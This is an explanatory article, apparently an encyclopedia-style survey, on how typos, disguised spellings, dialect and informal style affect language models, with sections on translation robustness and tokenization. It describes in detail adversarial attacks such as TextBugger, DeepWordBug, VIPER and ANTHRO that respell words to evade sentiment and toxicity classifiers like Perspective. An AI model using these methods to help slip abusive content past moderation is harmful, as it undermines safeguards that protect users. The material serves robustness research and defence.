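# Text perturbations from real users: how typos, disguised spellings, dialect and style affect language models

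## What counts as a text perturbation, and how everyday writing differs from a laboratory attack

A text perturbation is a version of a text that differs from another in spelling, grammar or style but means the same to a human reader. "I definately want a refund" is a perturbation of "I definitely want a refund". People mistype, spell by ear, write in a dialect or write the way they talk, and some disguise words to get past automatic filters. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to classify, translate or answer text, can give different outputs for the two versions. If a platform uses those outputs to remove comments, or a clinic uses them to answer patients, the way people write can affect what happens to them.

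Computer scientists first studied text perturbations as a security problem. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, trace the subject to spam filters, which senders could evade by adding harmless words to a message. In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier fail, and by 2018 several groups had written algorithms that altered text to similar effect. Those algorithms generate altered words by rule. Other researchers have since collected altered words that people really write, and results from the two kinds of work are easy to confuse because the words can look alike.

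### Perturbations and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a perturbed text that changes a model's output although the correct output is unchanged. In the literature on attacks, the altered text must keep the original meaning as far as possible and must change the model's output. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) drops the second requirement when it defines perturbations, so "suic1de" is a perturbation of "suicide" whatever score a classifier gives it. It becomes an adversarial example only for a classifier that gets it wrong, and the next version of that classifier may get it right.

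The condition $f(x') \neq f(x)$ compares the model's two outputs with each other, not with the correct answer, so a typo that turns a wrong answer into a right one also satisfies it. Researchers therefore commonly start from texts that the model handled correctly and report an attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that an attack changes. The requirement that both texts have the "same meaning" is also imprecise. Le and colleagues found spellings on social platforms such as "democRATs" and "repubLIEcans", which name the same people as the standard words but also insult them.

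### Five kinds of variation in what users write

Writers who know how to spell a word can still mistype it, as in "teh" for "the". Writers who are unsure of a spelling may go by sound and write "definately". Others deliberately disguise a word to hide it from software while keeping it readable to people. Le and colleagues give the example of "suic1de", which users write to avoid a platform's censorship.

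Dialect grammar and vocabulary follow the rules of a variety other than the standard one. In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, "she be working" means that she works regularly. Standard American English (SAE), the variety of schooling and most published text, needs an adverb to express this. Informal style includes lower-case writing, missing punctuation, abbreviations and lengthened words like "sooorry", an example from *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how models handle scrambled words.

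Dialect is on this list because a model may respond to it differently, but it is not an error. A person writing in AAE has not tried and failed to write SAE. The kinds of perturbation also overlap, and it is often impossible to tell from the spelling alone which one is present. "Stuppid" may come from a typing slip, an unsure speller, or a commenter who has learned that "stupid" triggers a filter.

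### How a laboratory attack works

A laboratory attack is an algorithm that generates perturbations by rule and searches for those that make a model fail. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes one such attack. Suppose the target is a commercial service that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker cannot see its internal workings but can send it any text and see its confidence score for each label, which researchers call a black-box setting. Let $F_y(x)$ be the service's confidence in the correct label $y$ for the text $x$.

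The attack first looks for the words that carry the prediction. It ranks the sentences by the confidence they receive for the correct label, then removes each word $w_j$ in turn and records how far the confidence falls:

$$C_{w_j} = F_y(w_1,\dots,w_m) - F_y(w_1,\dots,w_{j-1},w_{j+1},\dots,w_m)$$

The program starts with the highest-scoring word and generates five altered forms, or "bugs". From "foolish" it makes "f oolish" (an inserted space), "folish" (a deleted letter), "fooilsh" (two swapped neighbours), "fo0lish" (a look-alike character) and "silly" (a word with a similar meaning). It tries each form in the text, queries the service again and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. If this changes the label, the attack has succeeded; otherwise the program moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the program runs out of words or the text differs too much from the original,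 which Li and colleagues defined as a similarity below 0.8 between numerical encodings of the two texts. An attacker with access to the model's internals can skip the deletions and compute each word's influence directly from the model's gradients.

In one example, Amazon's service labelled a review negative with 100% confidence. After three changes, a space inside "weak" and look-alike characters in "Unfortunately" and "terrible", it labelled the review positive with 89% confidence. On a set of long film reviews, the attack succeeded every time against the Amazon and Microsoft services. Google's Perspective is a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how abusive a text is, for use in content moderation. The attack also worked against Perspective, but only 60.1% of the time, after altering 5.6% of the words.

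Li and colleagues also tried two defences. Running the text through a spelling checker before Perspective scored it cut the attack's success rate to 35.6%, though the checker repaired fewer than a tenth of the word substitutions, because substitutes such as "silly" are correctly spelled. Retraining on attacked texts helped more. On long film reviews, 86.7% of the attacks had succeeded against a recurrent network, a type of model common at the time. After retraining, the network misclassified 11.6% of the attacked reviews. But retraining works only if the defender knows the attack, and attackers seldom publish their methods.

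DeepWordBug, an attack by Gao and colleagues, uses only part of this loop. It scores each word, for instance by replacing it with an "unknown word" placeholder and measuring the change in the output. It then misspells the highest-scoring words with one fixed operation until it reaches a limit on edits, which was 30 characters in the main experiments. "Artist" becomes "Artsit" by swapping, "Arxist" by substitution, "Artst" by deletion or "Articst" by insertion. The program does not compare these misspellings to find the most damaging one, and it does not stop when the prediction changes.

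Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built VIPER (Visual Perturber) to imitate the look-alike spellings of online insults, such as "!d10t". It replaces each character independently with probability $p$, choosing from up to 20 visual neighbours, such as the same letter with an accent. VIPER needs no information about the model, yet performance fell by up to 82% on some tasks. Six human readers, asked to restore perturbed sentences, got at least 93% of the characters right on average, even at $p = 0.8$. Strictly speaking, VIPER falls outside the definition of a laboratory attack given above because, although it produces invented forms, it does not search for them.

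### Four questions behind "natural" and "artificial"

Calling a text perturbation natural or artificial combines four judgments that vary separately: whether the writer intended to deceive, who wrote the altered form, who chose where it appears, and whether there is a clean version to compare it with.

| Case | Intent to deceive | Who wrote the form | Who chose the place | Clean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
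| "teh" in a user's message | No | The user | The user | None, but easy to reconstruct |
| "suic1de" in a user's post | Yes, to evade a filter | The user | The user | None, but easy to reconstruct |
| An AAE sentence in a user's post | No | The user | The user | None; an SAE wording is a translation |
| A collected disguise that researchers put into another comment | Yes, at its source | A user | Researchers or their software | Yes |
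| TextBugger's output | Yes, as the premise of the test | A rule | A search | Yes |
| VIPER's output | Yes, as the premise of the test | A rule | Chance | Yes |

A harvested perturbation is one that a real person wrote and researchers collected. It becomes a transplanted perturbation once researchers insert it into a different sentence. A simulated perturbation comes from software that imitates what people write, for example by replacing letters with ones from neighbouring keys at a realistic rate.

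Intent matters because a person trying to get past a filter will try something else if the first disguise fails, while a person who mistypes will not. Who invented the altered spelling matters because it determines whether that spelling occurs outside the laboratory at all. Placement also matters, though it is easier to overlook. Someone who writes "suic1de" has altered the word most likely to trigger moderation, much as TextBugger alters the word with the highest score. Scattering real disguises at random over a comment can therefore make them both less realistic and less harmful.

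The clean version allows a paired test, which compares a model's outputs on two versions of a text that differ only in the perturbation. Without it, a higher error rate on misspelled messages might be due to the subjects hurried people write about rather than their spelling. Real messages have no clean version, so researchers have to make one by normalisation, which means rewriting non-standard text in standard spelling or grammar. Any mistake in the rewriting can distort the comparison.

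Some test sets are neither everyday writing nor laboratory attacks. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) had native speakers alter 40 simple questions, such as one about the capital of France, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The changes were ones that users might make. For example, someone typing Turkish on an English keyboard might write "s" for "ş". The speakers were not trying to deceive anyone, but they wrote the altered questions for a test, and each one has a clean original.

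### Average-case and worst-case error

Studies of user writing and studies of attacks usually report different quantities. Let $\ell(x')$ be 1 if the model gets the variant $x'$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let $U(x)$ be the distribution of variants of $x$ that users would write, with common ones weighted more heavily. The average-case error is the expected failure rate over that distribution:

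$$E_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim U(x)}\,\ell(x')$$

For the worst-case error, let $A(x)$ be the set of variants that the rules of the test permit, say all those within two character edits. A text counts as a failure if the model gets even one of them wrong:

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\max_{x' \in A(x)}\,\ell(x')$$

A model's average-case and worst-case error can differ widely. Suppose a text has ten equally likely variants, and each makes the model fail 5% of the time, independently of the others. The average-case error is 5%. The chance that the model gets all ten right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the worst-case error is about 40%. With a hundred variants, the worst-case error would be above 99%, while the average would still be 5%.

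Independence is a strong assumption. If the ten variants always failed together, because some texts are hard, the worst-case error would still be 5%. If no two failed together, it would be 50%. Real models fall somewhere between, and finding out where requires testing several variants of each text. An attack's search may also miss the most damaging variant, so the error rate it finds is a lower bound on the worst case.

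The TextBugger experiments show such a gap. When Li and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words in film reviews, between 0.8% and 2.7% of predictions changed across three kinds of model. When they used TextBugger's search to choose the alterations, the same models failed on 80.2% to 95.2% of the reviews, mostly after fewer alterations. Choosing words at random is only a proxy for what users do, and these were small models from 2018, so the figures illustrate the size of the gap but are weak evidence about current systems.

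Random changes can also substantially reduce accuracy. Across eight datasets, Gao and colleagues found that DeepWordBug reduced a word-based model's accuracy by a relative average of 68%, compared with 7% for random misspellings. On a set of spam emails, however, random misspellings alone reduced it by 30%. VIPER also reduced performance without any search. The damage depends on how much of the text changes as well as which words change.

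Whether the average or the worst case is more useful depends on the application. A translation company concerned about customers' typos needs the average. A moderator facing determined evaders has reason to look at the worst case, although someone typing by hand makes only a few attempts and usually doesn't see the classifier's confidence after each one.

### What a misspelling does to a model's input

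A language model processes text as tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A tokenizer divides the text into these tokens, and the model uses each token's number to look up a vector of values learned in training. Developers derive the vocabulary from a large body of text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words end up as one token and rarer ones as several. Altıntaş and colleagues note that even "teh" is likely to get its own token if it appears often enough in that body of text.

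Most misspellings are rarer than that. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives an example from a real tokenizer in which "young" is a single token, but "youneg", with one stray letter, is split into "you" and "neg". Neither piece is related to age, and the model has to recover the word from the context. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but "asssembly" is split into "ass" and "sembly". The second piece hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so the model has had little chance to learn how to handle it. Disguise and informal style can have similar effects, because GPT-4's tokenizer also splits a word differently depending on capitals, leading spaces and neighbouring symbols, as Rabe (2026) shows with "strawberry" in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*.

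The word-based models of 2018 had a dictionary of whole words and mapped everything outside it to one "unknown" entry, so the model lost the misspelled word. Gao and colleagues found that it made little difference which letters they changed, since every misspelling led to the same entry. Current tokenizers preserve the letters in some form. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* cites later tests of several large language models in which GPT-4, released in 2023, was the most resistant to misspellings and came close to human readers.

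An unusual split need not change the output, and correctly spelled words can be split too. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) shows "Ostriches" split into "O", "str", "ich" and "es", and treats such splits as a possible cause of errors in their own right. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested splitting without misspelling by giving Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, correctly written Chinese text cut into single characters instead of the usual tokens. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.2% on a test of general knowledge and from 78.8% to 76.8% on arithmetic problems. These losses are small for such a drastic change of input, which suggests that much of the harm from a typo comes from the letters it removes or replaces, at least in models of this kind.

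The choice of tokenizer still matters. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers. Two unconventional tokenizers, one that works on single bytes and one that looks ahead in the text before splitting it, were substantially more robust to altered text than the standard ones. Noisy spelling also hurt performance disproportionately in languages other than English.

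### Whether people notice a laboratory attack

Text written to attack a filter, such as a fake review or a phishing email, usually has to get past the software and then convince a human reader. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, ACL 2023) asked 378 adults to judge the output of nine attacks, all of which replace whole words rather than misspelling them. The texts were film and service reviews of at most 50 words for which the attacks had changed a sentiment classifier's prediction. The researchers recruited 178 participants through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks and paid the others through a survey platform; 136 were native or bilingual speakers of English.

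Each participant first saw five attacked and five original texts, mixed together and without their counterparts. For each text, they said whether it was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They judged 60.33% of the attacked texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. In the attacked texts they suspected, they identified 45.28% of the replaced words. This rose to 52.38% in a second part, where they knew how many words to look for.

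Many of the attacks had also changed the meaning of the text. Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the originals but only 71.86% of the attacked texts. For two of the nine attacks, the figure was 55.4%, not much better than guessing. If a favourable review no longer reads as favourable, a classifier that changes its label is correct, and the text is not an adversarial example. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed less often in practice than published rates indicate wherever people read the result.

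Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) found similar evidence in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*. They showed people original reviews beside versions altered by TextFooler, one of the nine attacks. Judges rated 17% of the altered film reviews and 10% of the altered customer reviews "very close" to their originals. In one customer review, the attack had changed "cables from the us and china" to "yarn from the us and porcelain".

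None of this applies directly to TextBugger's misspellings, DeepWordBug or VIPER, because Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks on characters, reasoning that people spot them easily and spelling checkers can undo them. The user study by Li and colleagues suggests that TextBugger's changes are less disruptive and harder to spot. Its 297 online workers labelled 94.9% of TextBugger's texts correctly, against 95.5% of the originals. They marked 30.1% of the inserted bugs, compared with 38.0% of the errors already present in the reviews. The bugs were therefore inconspicuous among ordinary mistakes, but that does not mean people would have written them. The paper introducing ANTHRO, an attack built from collected spellings, later measured the difference between such bugs and what people write.

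Whether readers notice a misspelling is a poor test of whether it is realistic. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* that readers can see most changes to a text, and that a message can still serve its purpose as long as they can read it. A person who sees "suic1de" in a post notices the digit immediately but has no reason to suspect that a computer made the change.

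## Spelling errors from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays in machine translation

In 2017, researchers studying how translation software handles human spelling mistakes had no dataset that paired people's misspelled sentences with corrected versions and translations. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, instead collected mistakes from one set of texts and inserted them into another. They called the result "natural noise", although the real misspellings no longer appeared where people had made them.

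### Building the error tables

Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles, so a program can compare them to find spelling corrections. When an editor changes only one word in a sentence, the old word is often a mistake and the new word its correction. Belinkov and Bisk took their French pairs from a corpus that Max and Wisniewski built this way in 2010. Most of the edits in it correct accents, verb endings or words that sound alike. For German, Belinkov and Bisk combined a smaller set of Wikipedia corrections with texts by language learners. Their Czech errors came from hand-annotated essays by non-native speakers.

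They used these pairs to make a look-up table for each language, listing the wrong forms that people had written for each correct word. The French table covered 65,156 words, the Czech one 6,036 and the German one 1,344, with 2.5 to 2.7 wrong forms per word on average. A program then replaced every word in transcripts of TED talks that had an entry in the table. If a word had several wrong forms, the program picked one at random, with equal probability. This altered 41% of the words in the French test text, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech.

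The talks already had English translations, so every altered sentence came with a clean version and a correct translation, which made a paired test possible. However, the placement and frequency of the errors were less realistic. Few people misspell two words in five, and choosing errors with equal probability gives a rare slip the same weight as a very common mistake.

### Translation quality with and without errors

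Belinkov and Bisk tested three neural systems that translate into English. Nematus splits words into pieces by byte-pair encoding. Char2char reads and writes single characters. CharCNN treats words as units but computes each word's representation from short runs of its letters. Belinkov and Bisk used existing German and Czech versions of Nematus and char2char, and trained charCNN themselves for all three languages.

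They measured quality with BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the system's output that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. The factor containing $r$ and $c$ lowers the score of translations that are too short. Good translations can differ in wording, so a useful system may score well below 100. BLEU is most informative for comparing two outputs for the same text.

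For comparison, Belinkov and Bisk also altered the text by rule. They swapped two neighbouring letters in a word ("noise" to "nosie"), replaced one letter with another next to it on the keyboard ("noide"), or scrambled the whole word ("iones").

| Source language and system | Clean text | Human errors | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 |
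| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 1.50 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 0.25 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 0.66 |

A fourth rule, which shuffled all the letters of a word except the first and last, lowered translation quality about as much as a single swap. CharCNN scored 9.71 on French text altered this way.

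Human errors cut every system's BLEU score by more than half. They appear less harmful than the rule-made errors, but they also affected fewer words. Keyboard typos and scrambling affected essentially every word, and swaps affected every word of four letters or more, while the tables of human errors affected only about half the words or fewer. The scores therefore do not show whether one human misspelling does less harm than one random typo.

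The scores are also a poor guide to performance on text with an ordinary number of mistakes. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) inserted human errors from much the same sources into the same kind of talks, at varying rates. With 3.3% of the French words misspelled, the system's BLEU score fell from 39.61 to 37.34. At 13.5% it was 30.48, and at 53.7% it was 11.48. A loss of about two points is a better guess at the average effect on a careless writer's text than the 25 points charCNN lost.

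Belinkov and Bisk also tried correcting the misspelled talks with Google's spelling checker, accepting its first suggestion each time, before running them through Google Translate. In French, the errors had reduced the BLEU score from 43.3 to 16.7, and the checker raised it to 21.4. In German, it raised the score from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text. In Czech, it lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. The Czech checker often offered a long list of inflected forms, and choosing the right one probably requires knowledge of the sentence's grammar.

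### Whether training on artificial errors helps with human ones

A developer can generate artificial errors in any quantity and any language, whereas human errors are laborious to collect. If a model trained on random typos also learned to read real misspellings, developers would have a cheap solution. Belinkov and Bisk tested this by retraining charCNN on altered versions of its training text and then testing each retrained model on every kind of error. These are the BLEU scores for French:

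| Training text | Clean text | Human errors | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 |
| Swapped letters | 39.01 | 16.43 | 42.56 | 4.85 | 2.72 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 16.86 | 10.56 | 38.88 | 1.08 |
| Scrambled words | 39.53 | 16.63 | 39.46 | 3.11 | 39.73 |
| Human errors | 28.77 | 36.00 | 12.45 | 6.61 | 1.03 |
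| Scrambled words and keyboard typos | 39.23 | 18.71 | 38.85 | 38.22 | 39.13 |
| Scrambled words, keyboard typos and human errors | 36.97 | 31.77 | 36.92 | 35.25 | 36.64 |

Training on one kind of error protected the model mainly against that kind. Training on scrambled words also helped with swapped letters, which are a mild form of scrambling, but not the reverse. Training on artificial errors hardly helped with human ones. Across the three languages, no kind or mixture of artificial errors raised the score on human errors by more than 1.6 points compared with training on clean text, and in Czech they all lowered it.

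Training on human errors raised the German model's score on misspelled text from 14.02 to 34.59, almost its original score on clean text, but lowered its score on clean text to 25.79. Training on a mix of human errors, scrambled words and keyboard typos recovered much of that loss and gave the best average score across all the tests in each language.

The model's success with human errors may not extend to new misspellings, because the errors for training and testing came from the same tables. The model could therefore learn that a particular wrong form stands for a particular word. Belinkov and Bisk checked that this overlap did not reduce the share of test words that were new to the model, but their check does not show how well the model would translate a misspelling that appears in neither the tables nor the training text.

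The researchers examined about 40 of the German mistakes by hand to find out why artificial errors had helped so little. About a third followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless"), and another third left out letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren" ("to experience"). None of the rules used to generate artificial errors imitated pronunciation or changed the length of a word. A model designed to ignore the order of letters was not built to handle such changes either. On French, it scored 34.26 whether or not the words were scrambled, but only 12.58 on human errors.

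Karpukhin and colleagues at Facebook added the missing operations. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance each of a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. They drew new errors on every pass through the data, so the model trained on many variants of each sentence. They used human errors only for testing.

This time the training also helped with human errors. With the maximum number of these errors inserted, the German score rose from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss they had caused. French recovered 28% of its loss and Czech 21%, and scores on clean text changed by less than one point. Deletions mattered most. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed them from the German training mixture, the score on human errors fell to 14.96, whereas removing swaps barely changed it.

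The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Artificial errors can prepare a model for human ones if they change words in some of the ways people do, but swaps and keyboard typos alone are not enough. The training also helped mostly on heavily misspelled text. When only 2% to 3% of the words contained human errors, it raised scores by 1.15 points in French and 0.22 in German, and lowered them by 0.12 in Czech. The same question comes up later for abusive spellings, where ANTHRO's developers trained classifiers on the disguises they had harvested.

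### MTNT: Reddit comments as people wrote them

Error tables contain single words, so they miss most of what makes online writing unusual. *MTNT* (Machine Translation of Noisy Text; Michel and Neubig, 2018) uses whole Reddit comments, kept as posted. Professionals translated the English comments into French and Japanese, and the French and Japanese comments into English.

After removing posts by bots and posts with links, Michel and Neubig selected comments unlike the text on which developers usually train translation systems. An English or French comment had to contain at least one word absent from a large reference corpus. In all three languages, at least one line of the comment also had to be less probable, according to a simple language model, than 99% of the lines in that corpus. They then discarded the most extreme cases, such as pictures made of keyboard characters, and sampled 15,000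 comments per language. After checking translations by hand, they kept about 1,000 sentence pairs in each direction for testing. The spellings and their positions all come from users, but MTNT contains more unusual writing than Reddit as a whole.

The comments include abbreviations such as "tbh" ("to be honest"), spoken forms such as "wanna", emojis, site jargon such as "upvote", and mixtures of languages such as "This is so kawaii" ("kawaii" is Japanese for "cute"). Michel and Neubig also count dialects such as AAE and Québécois as types of "noise", though these are not errors. Misspellings are a small part of the noise. A commercial checker found 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words in the English test comments, which is ten times the rate in a standard news test set but far below the 40% or more of words that Belinkov and Bisk altered.

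A translation system trained on parliamentary proceedings and news commentary scored 33.52 BLEU on news and 21.77 on the Reddit comments when translating from English into French. From French into English, it scored 28.93 and 23.27. The comments have no clean versions for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from spelling rather than slang or subject matter. Some of it comes from the system's formal style. The system often wrote "I do not" where the human translator had written "I don't", which BLEU counts as a mismatch even though the meaning is right.

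Michel and Neubig then trained the system briefly on other Reddit comments and their translations. Its score rose by 3 to 8 points depending on the languages, and for French into English it reached 30.29, close to its score on ordinary online discussions of the news. The retrained system still mistranslated some comments. It turned one user's "je suis pas catho", informal French for "I'm not Catholic", into "I'm not catho!"

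Training on random typos did not help with such comments. Karpukhin and colleagues tried their method on MTNT, and the score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English. They called the result preliminary but thought it unsurprising, since random changes to a letter or two will not produce conventional shortenings such as "catho" for "catholique".

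### How large language models translate noisy text

These systems are now outdated, and *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) repeated both kinds of test with newer and larger ones. It compared OPUS, a family of small models each trained for one language pair, with three larger systems: NLLB, a translation model covering 202 languages; Tower, an open large language model adapted for translation; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

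The researchers scored translations with COMET, a trained model that compares a translation with the original and a human reference and depends less on exact wording than BLEU does. To test artificial errors, they altered between 10% and 100% of the words in a set of clean sentences, then fitted a line to the falling scores to estimate how many points each system would lose if every word contained an error.

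They also found a way to run a paired test on real posts. An existing dataset, MultiLexNorm, contains social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with normalised versions that people had written by hand. Between 7% and 9% of the words in the English, German and Spanish posts were non-standard. Peters and Martins translated both versions of each post. MultiLexNorm has no reference translations, so they used a quality estimator $Q$, a model that scores a translation from the source text alone:

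$$\Delta = Q(x_{\text{clean}}, y_{\text{clean}}) - Q(x_{\text{clean}}, y_{\text{noisy}})$$

Here $y_{\text{clean}}$ and $y_{\text{noisy}}$ are the translations of the normalised and the original post. Both are judged against the normalised post, $x_{\text{clean}}$, and a value near zero means the user's spelling made little difference.

| System | Clean sentences, English–French (COMET) | Estimated loss with a swap in every word | Estimated loss with a keyboard typo in every word | Loss on real posts, English–German ($\Delta$) |
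|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | 71.02 | 73.35 | 6.54 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | 21.81 | 25.07 | 2.73 |
| Tower | 88.79 | 18.70 | 27.13 | 1.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | 4.46 | 8.17 | 1.15 |

The four systems translated clean English sentences almost equally well, so overall translation quality does not fully explain their differences on altered text. On real posts, GPT-3.5 lost between 0.72 and 1.32 points across four language pairs, at most a third of what OPUS lost. GPT-3.5 also scored highest on MTNT.

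None of the open systems used techniques designed to make them robust to misspellings, and Peters and Martins could not establish why some held up better than others. Size and multilingual training are not enough to explain the difference. Of two multilingual translation models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, one held up about as well as the larger NLLB and the other failed nearly as badly as OPUS. Large models are probably more robust partly because their training text contains many real misspellings. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports a result consistent with this explanation. When errors were put into the instruction rather than the text to be translated, uniformly random errors did more harm on average than realistic ones.

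Correcting text before translation has become less useful as the models have improved. Peters and Martins ran MTNT's English comments through two automatic correctors before translating them into French, and every system's score fell by at least one point. The stronger corrector improved 29.2% of Tower's translations and made 34.5% worse. The comments contained few misspellings, and the correctors introduced new mistakes.

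Misspellings still cause some losses, which vary by language. With a swap in every word, GPT-3.5 lost about 21 points when translating from Korean into English, against 4 to 7 points for the other language pairs. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) also used error tables from Wikipedia's edit history, for six languages. It tested classification and labelling rather than translation, and nine models of up to 13 billion parameters lost 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points on average. GPT-3.5 and Tower were already old when Peters and Martins published the final version of their study in July 2025. Today's leading models are much stronger in general and probably lose less to misspellings, although this is inferred from the trend rather than measured.

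Losing slang and tone is a different problem, and tests on normalised posts can miss it. If a system translates an excited, slangy message into a correct but stiff sentence, an estimator that sees only the normalised post is unlikely to lower the score. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) gives an example with two Chinese sentences that both express disappointment in an event, one formal and one in social media style. A translation model rendered the formal sentence properly in Japanese but lost the slang and tone of the other. One example cannot show how often this happens, and measuring it requires reference translations by people who know the slang of both languages. Such annotators are hard to find, according to the paper.

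## ANTHRO: disguised words mined from 18 million online texts and used as an attack

The error tables from translation research mostly contain mistakes by people who were trying to spell correctly. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) made a similar collection from online abuse, where many writers alter words on purpose. Their program, ANTHRO, looks up how people have respelled a word and uses those spellings to attack toxicity classifiers. People wrote the altered words, but a search algorithm selects which words to replace and which spellings to use. ANTHRO is therefore a laboratory attack made from transplanted perturbations. Its results against Google's Perspective suggest that much of the damage comes from the search.

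### How ANTHRO finds altered spellings

Le and colleagues gathered 18.3 million texts from nine datasets that they expected to contain many altered words. The largest held 12.7 million hateful comments from online news. The others included about 2 million toxic comments from Wikipedia, 2 million abusive texts from Reddit, 1.2 million search queries on sensitive subjects, some tweets and a list of 1,900 bad words. The news comments and search queries are private, so outside researchers cannot rebuild most of the collection.

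Nobody had marked the altered words in these texts, so Le and colleagues used sound to recognise them. A reader who sees "republikan" in a sentence about politics will understand "republican", because the two words sound the same. The researchers call this combination of similar sound, similar meaning and different spelling the SMS property.

ANTHRO compares the sounds of words with an adapted version of Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and a few other letters, and replaces each remaining consonant with a digit shared by similar consonants, so "d" and "t" both become 3. "Smith" and "Smyth" both get the code S530, where 5 stands for "m", 3 stands for "t", and the zero pads the code to four characters.

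Soundex works poorly on disguised words. It does not treat the zero in "mor0ns" as an "o", and because it keeps only the first letter, it often gives unrelated words the same code. For example, "dirty" and "dart" are both D630. The extended version, SOUNDEX++, treats look-alike characters as the letters they resemble. It also has a setting, the phonetic level $k$, that keeps the first $k+1$ letters as written and encodes only the rest. At $k=0$ SOUNDEX++ behaves much like Soundex, but at $k=1$ "dirty" becomes DI630 and "dart" becomes DA630.

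ANTHRO computes the code of every word in the collection and files the words in a hash table, a data structure that retrieves everything stored under a given code in one step. There is one table for each phonetic level. The table for $k=1$ looks like this if the whole collection consists of the sentences "the demokRATs are dirrrty" and "the democrats arre not dirty":

| Code | Words stored under it |
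|---|---|
| TH000 | the |
| DE5263 | democrats, demokRATs |
| AR000 | are, arre |
| DI630 | dirty, dirrrty |
| NO300 | not |

Words with the same code can still look very different, so ANTHRO also limits the edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another. For a target word $w^*$, it returns

$$G_k^d(w^*) = \{\, w \in H_k[S(w^*,k)] : \text{Lev}(w^*, w) \le d \,\}$$

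Here $S(w^*,k)$ is the word's SOUNDEX++ code, $H_k$ is the table for level $k$, Lev is the edit distance and $d$ is the largest distance allowed.

Suppose the target is "democrats", with $k=1$ and $d=1$. SOUNDEX++ keeps "de" and encodes "m", "c", "r" and "t" as 5, 2, 6 and 3. The table holds two words under DE5263, "democrats" and "demokRATs". For this example to work, the program must ignore capitals when it measures distance. The two words then differ by one substitution, "k" for "c", so ANTHRO returns both, with the capitals in "demokRATs" intact.

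With $k=1$, the code for "dirty" is DI630. "Dirrrty" has the same code because Soundex counts a run of the same consonant once. It is two insertions away from "dirty", so ANTHRO returns it at $d=2$ but not at $d=1$.

Stricter settings preserve the meaning better but miss more of the spellings people use. At $k=1$, ANTHRO cannot find "durty" from "dirty" because the second letters differ. It can still return the wrong word, such as "dirt", which has the same code as "dirty" and is one deletion away. The published formula has no step that excludes other dictionary words, so the more than 600,000 "human-written text perturbations" that Le and colleagues report may include ordinary words that happen to resemble the target.

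The method also collects spellings regardless of why people wrote them, so it includes typing slips such as "sht" for "shot" along with deliberate disguises. Most of the words it covers are not abusive. Le and colleagues chose $k=1$ and $d=1$ for their attacks. These settings exclude "dirrrty" and "de-pres-sion", another spelling they found online, because each needs two insertions.

### Which altered words people actually write

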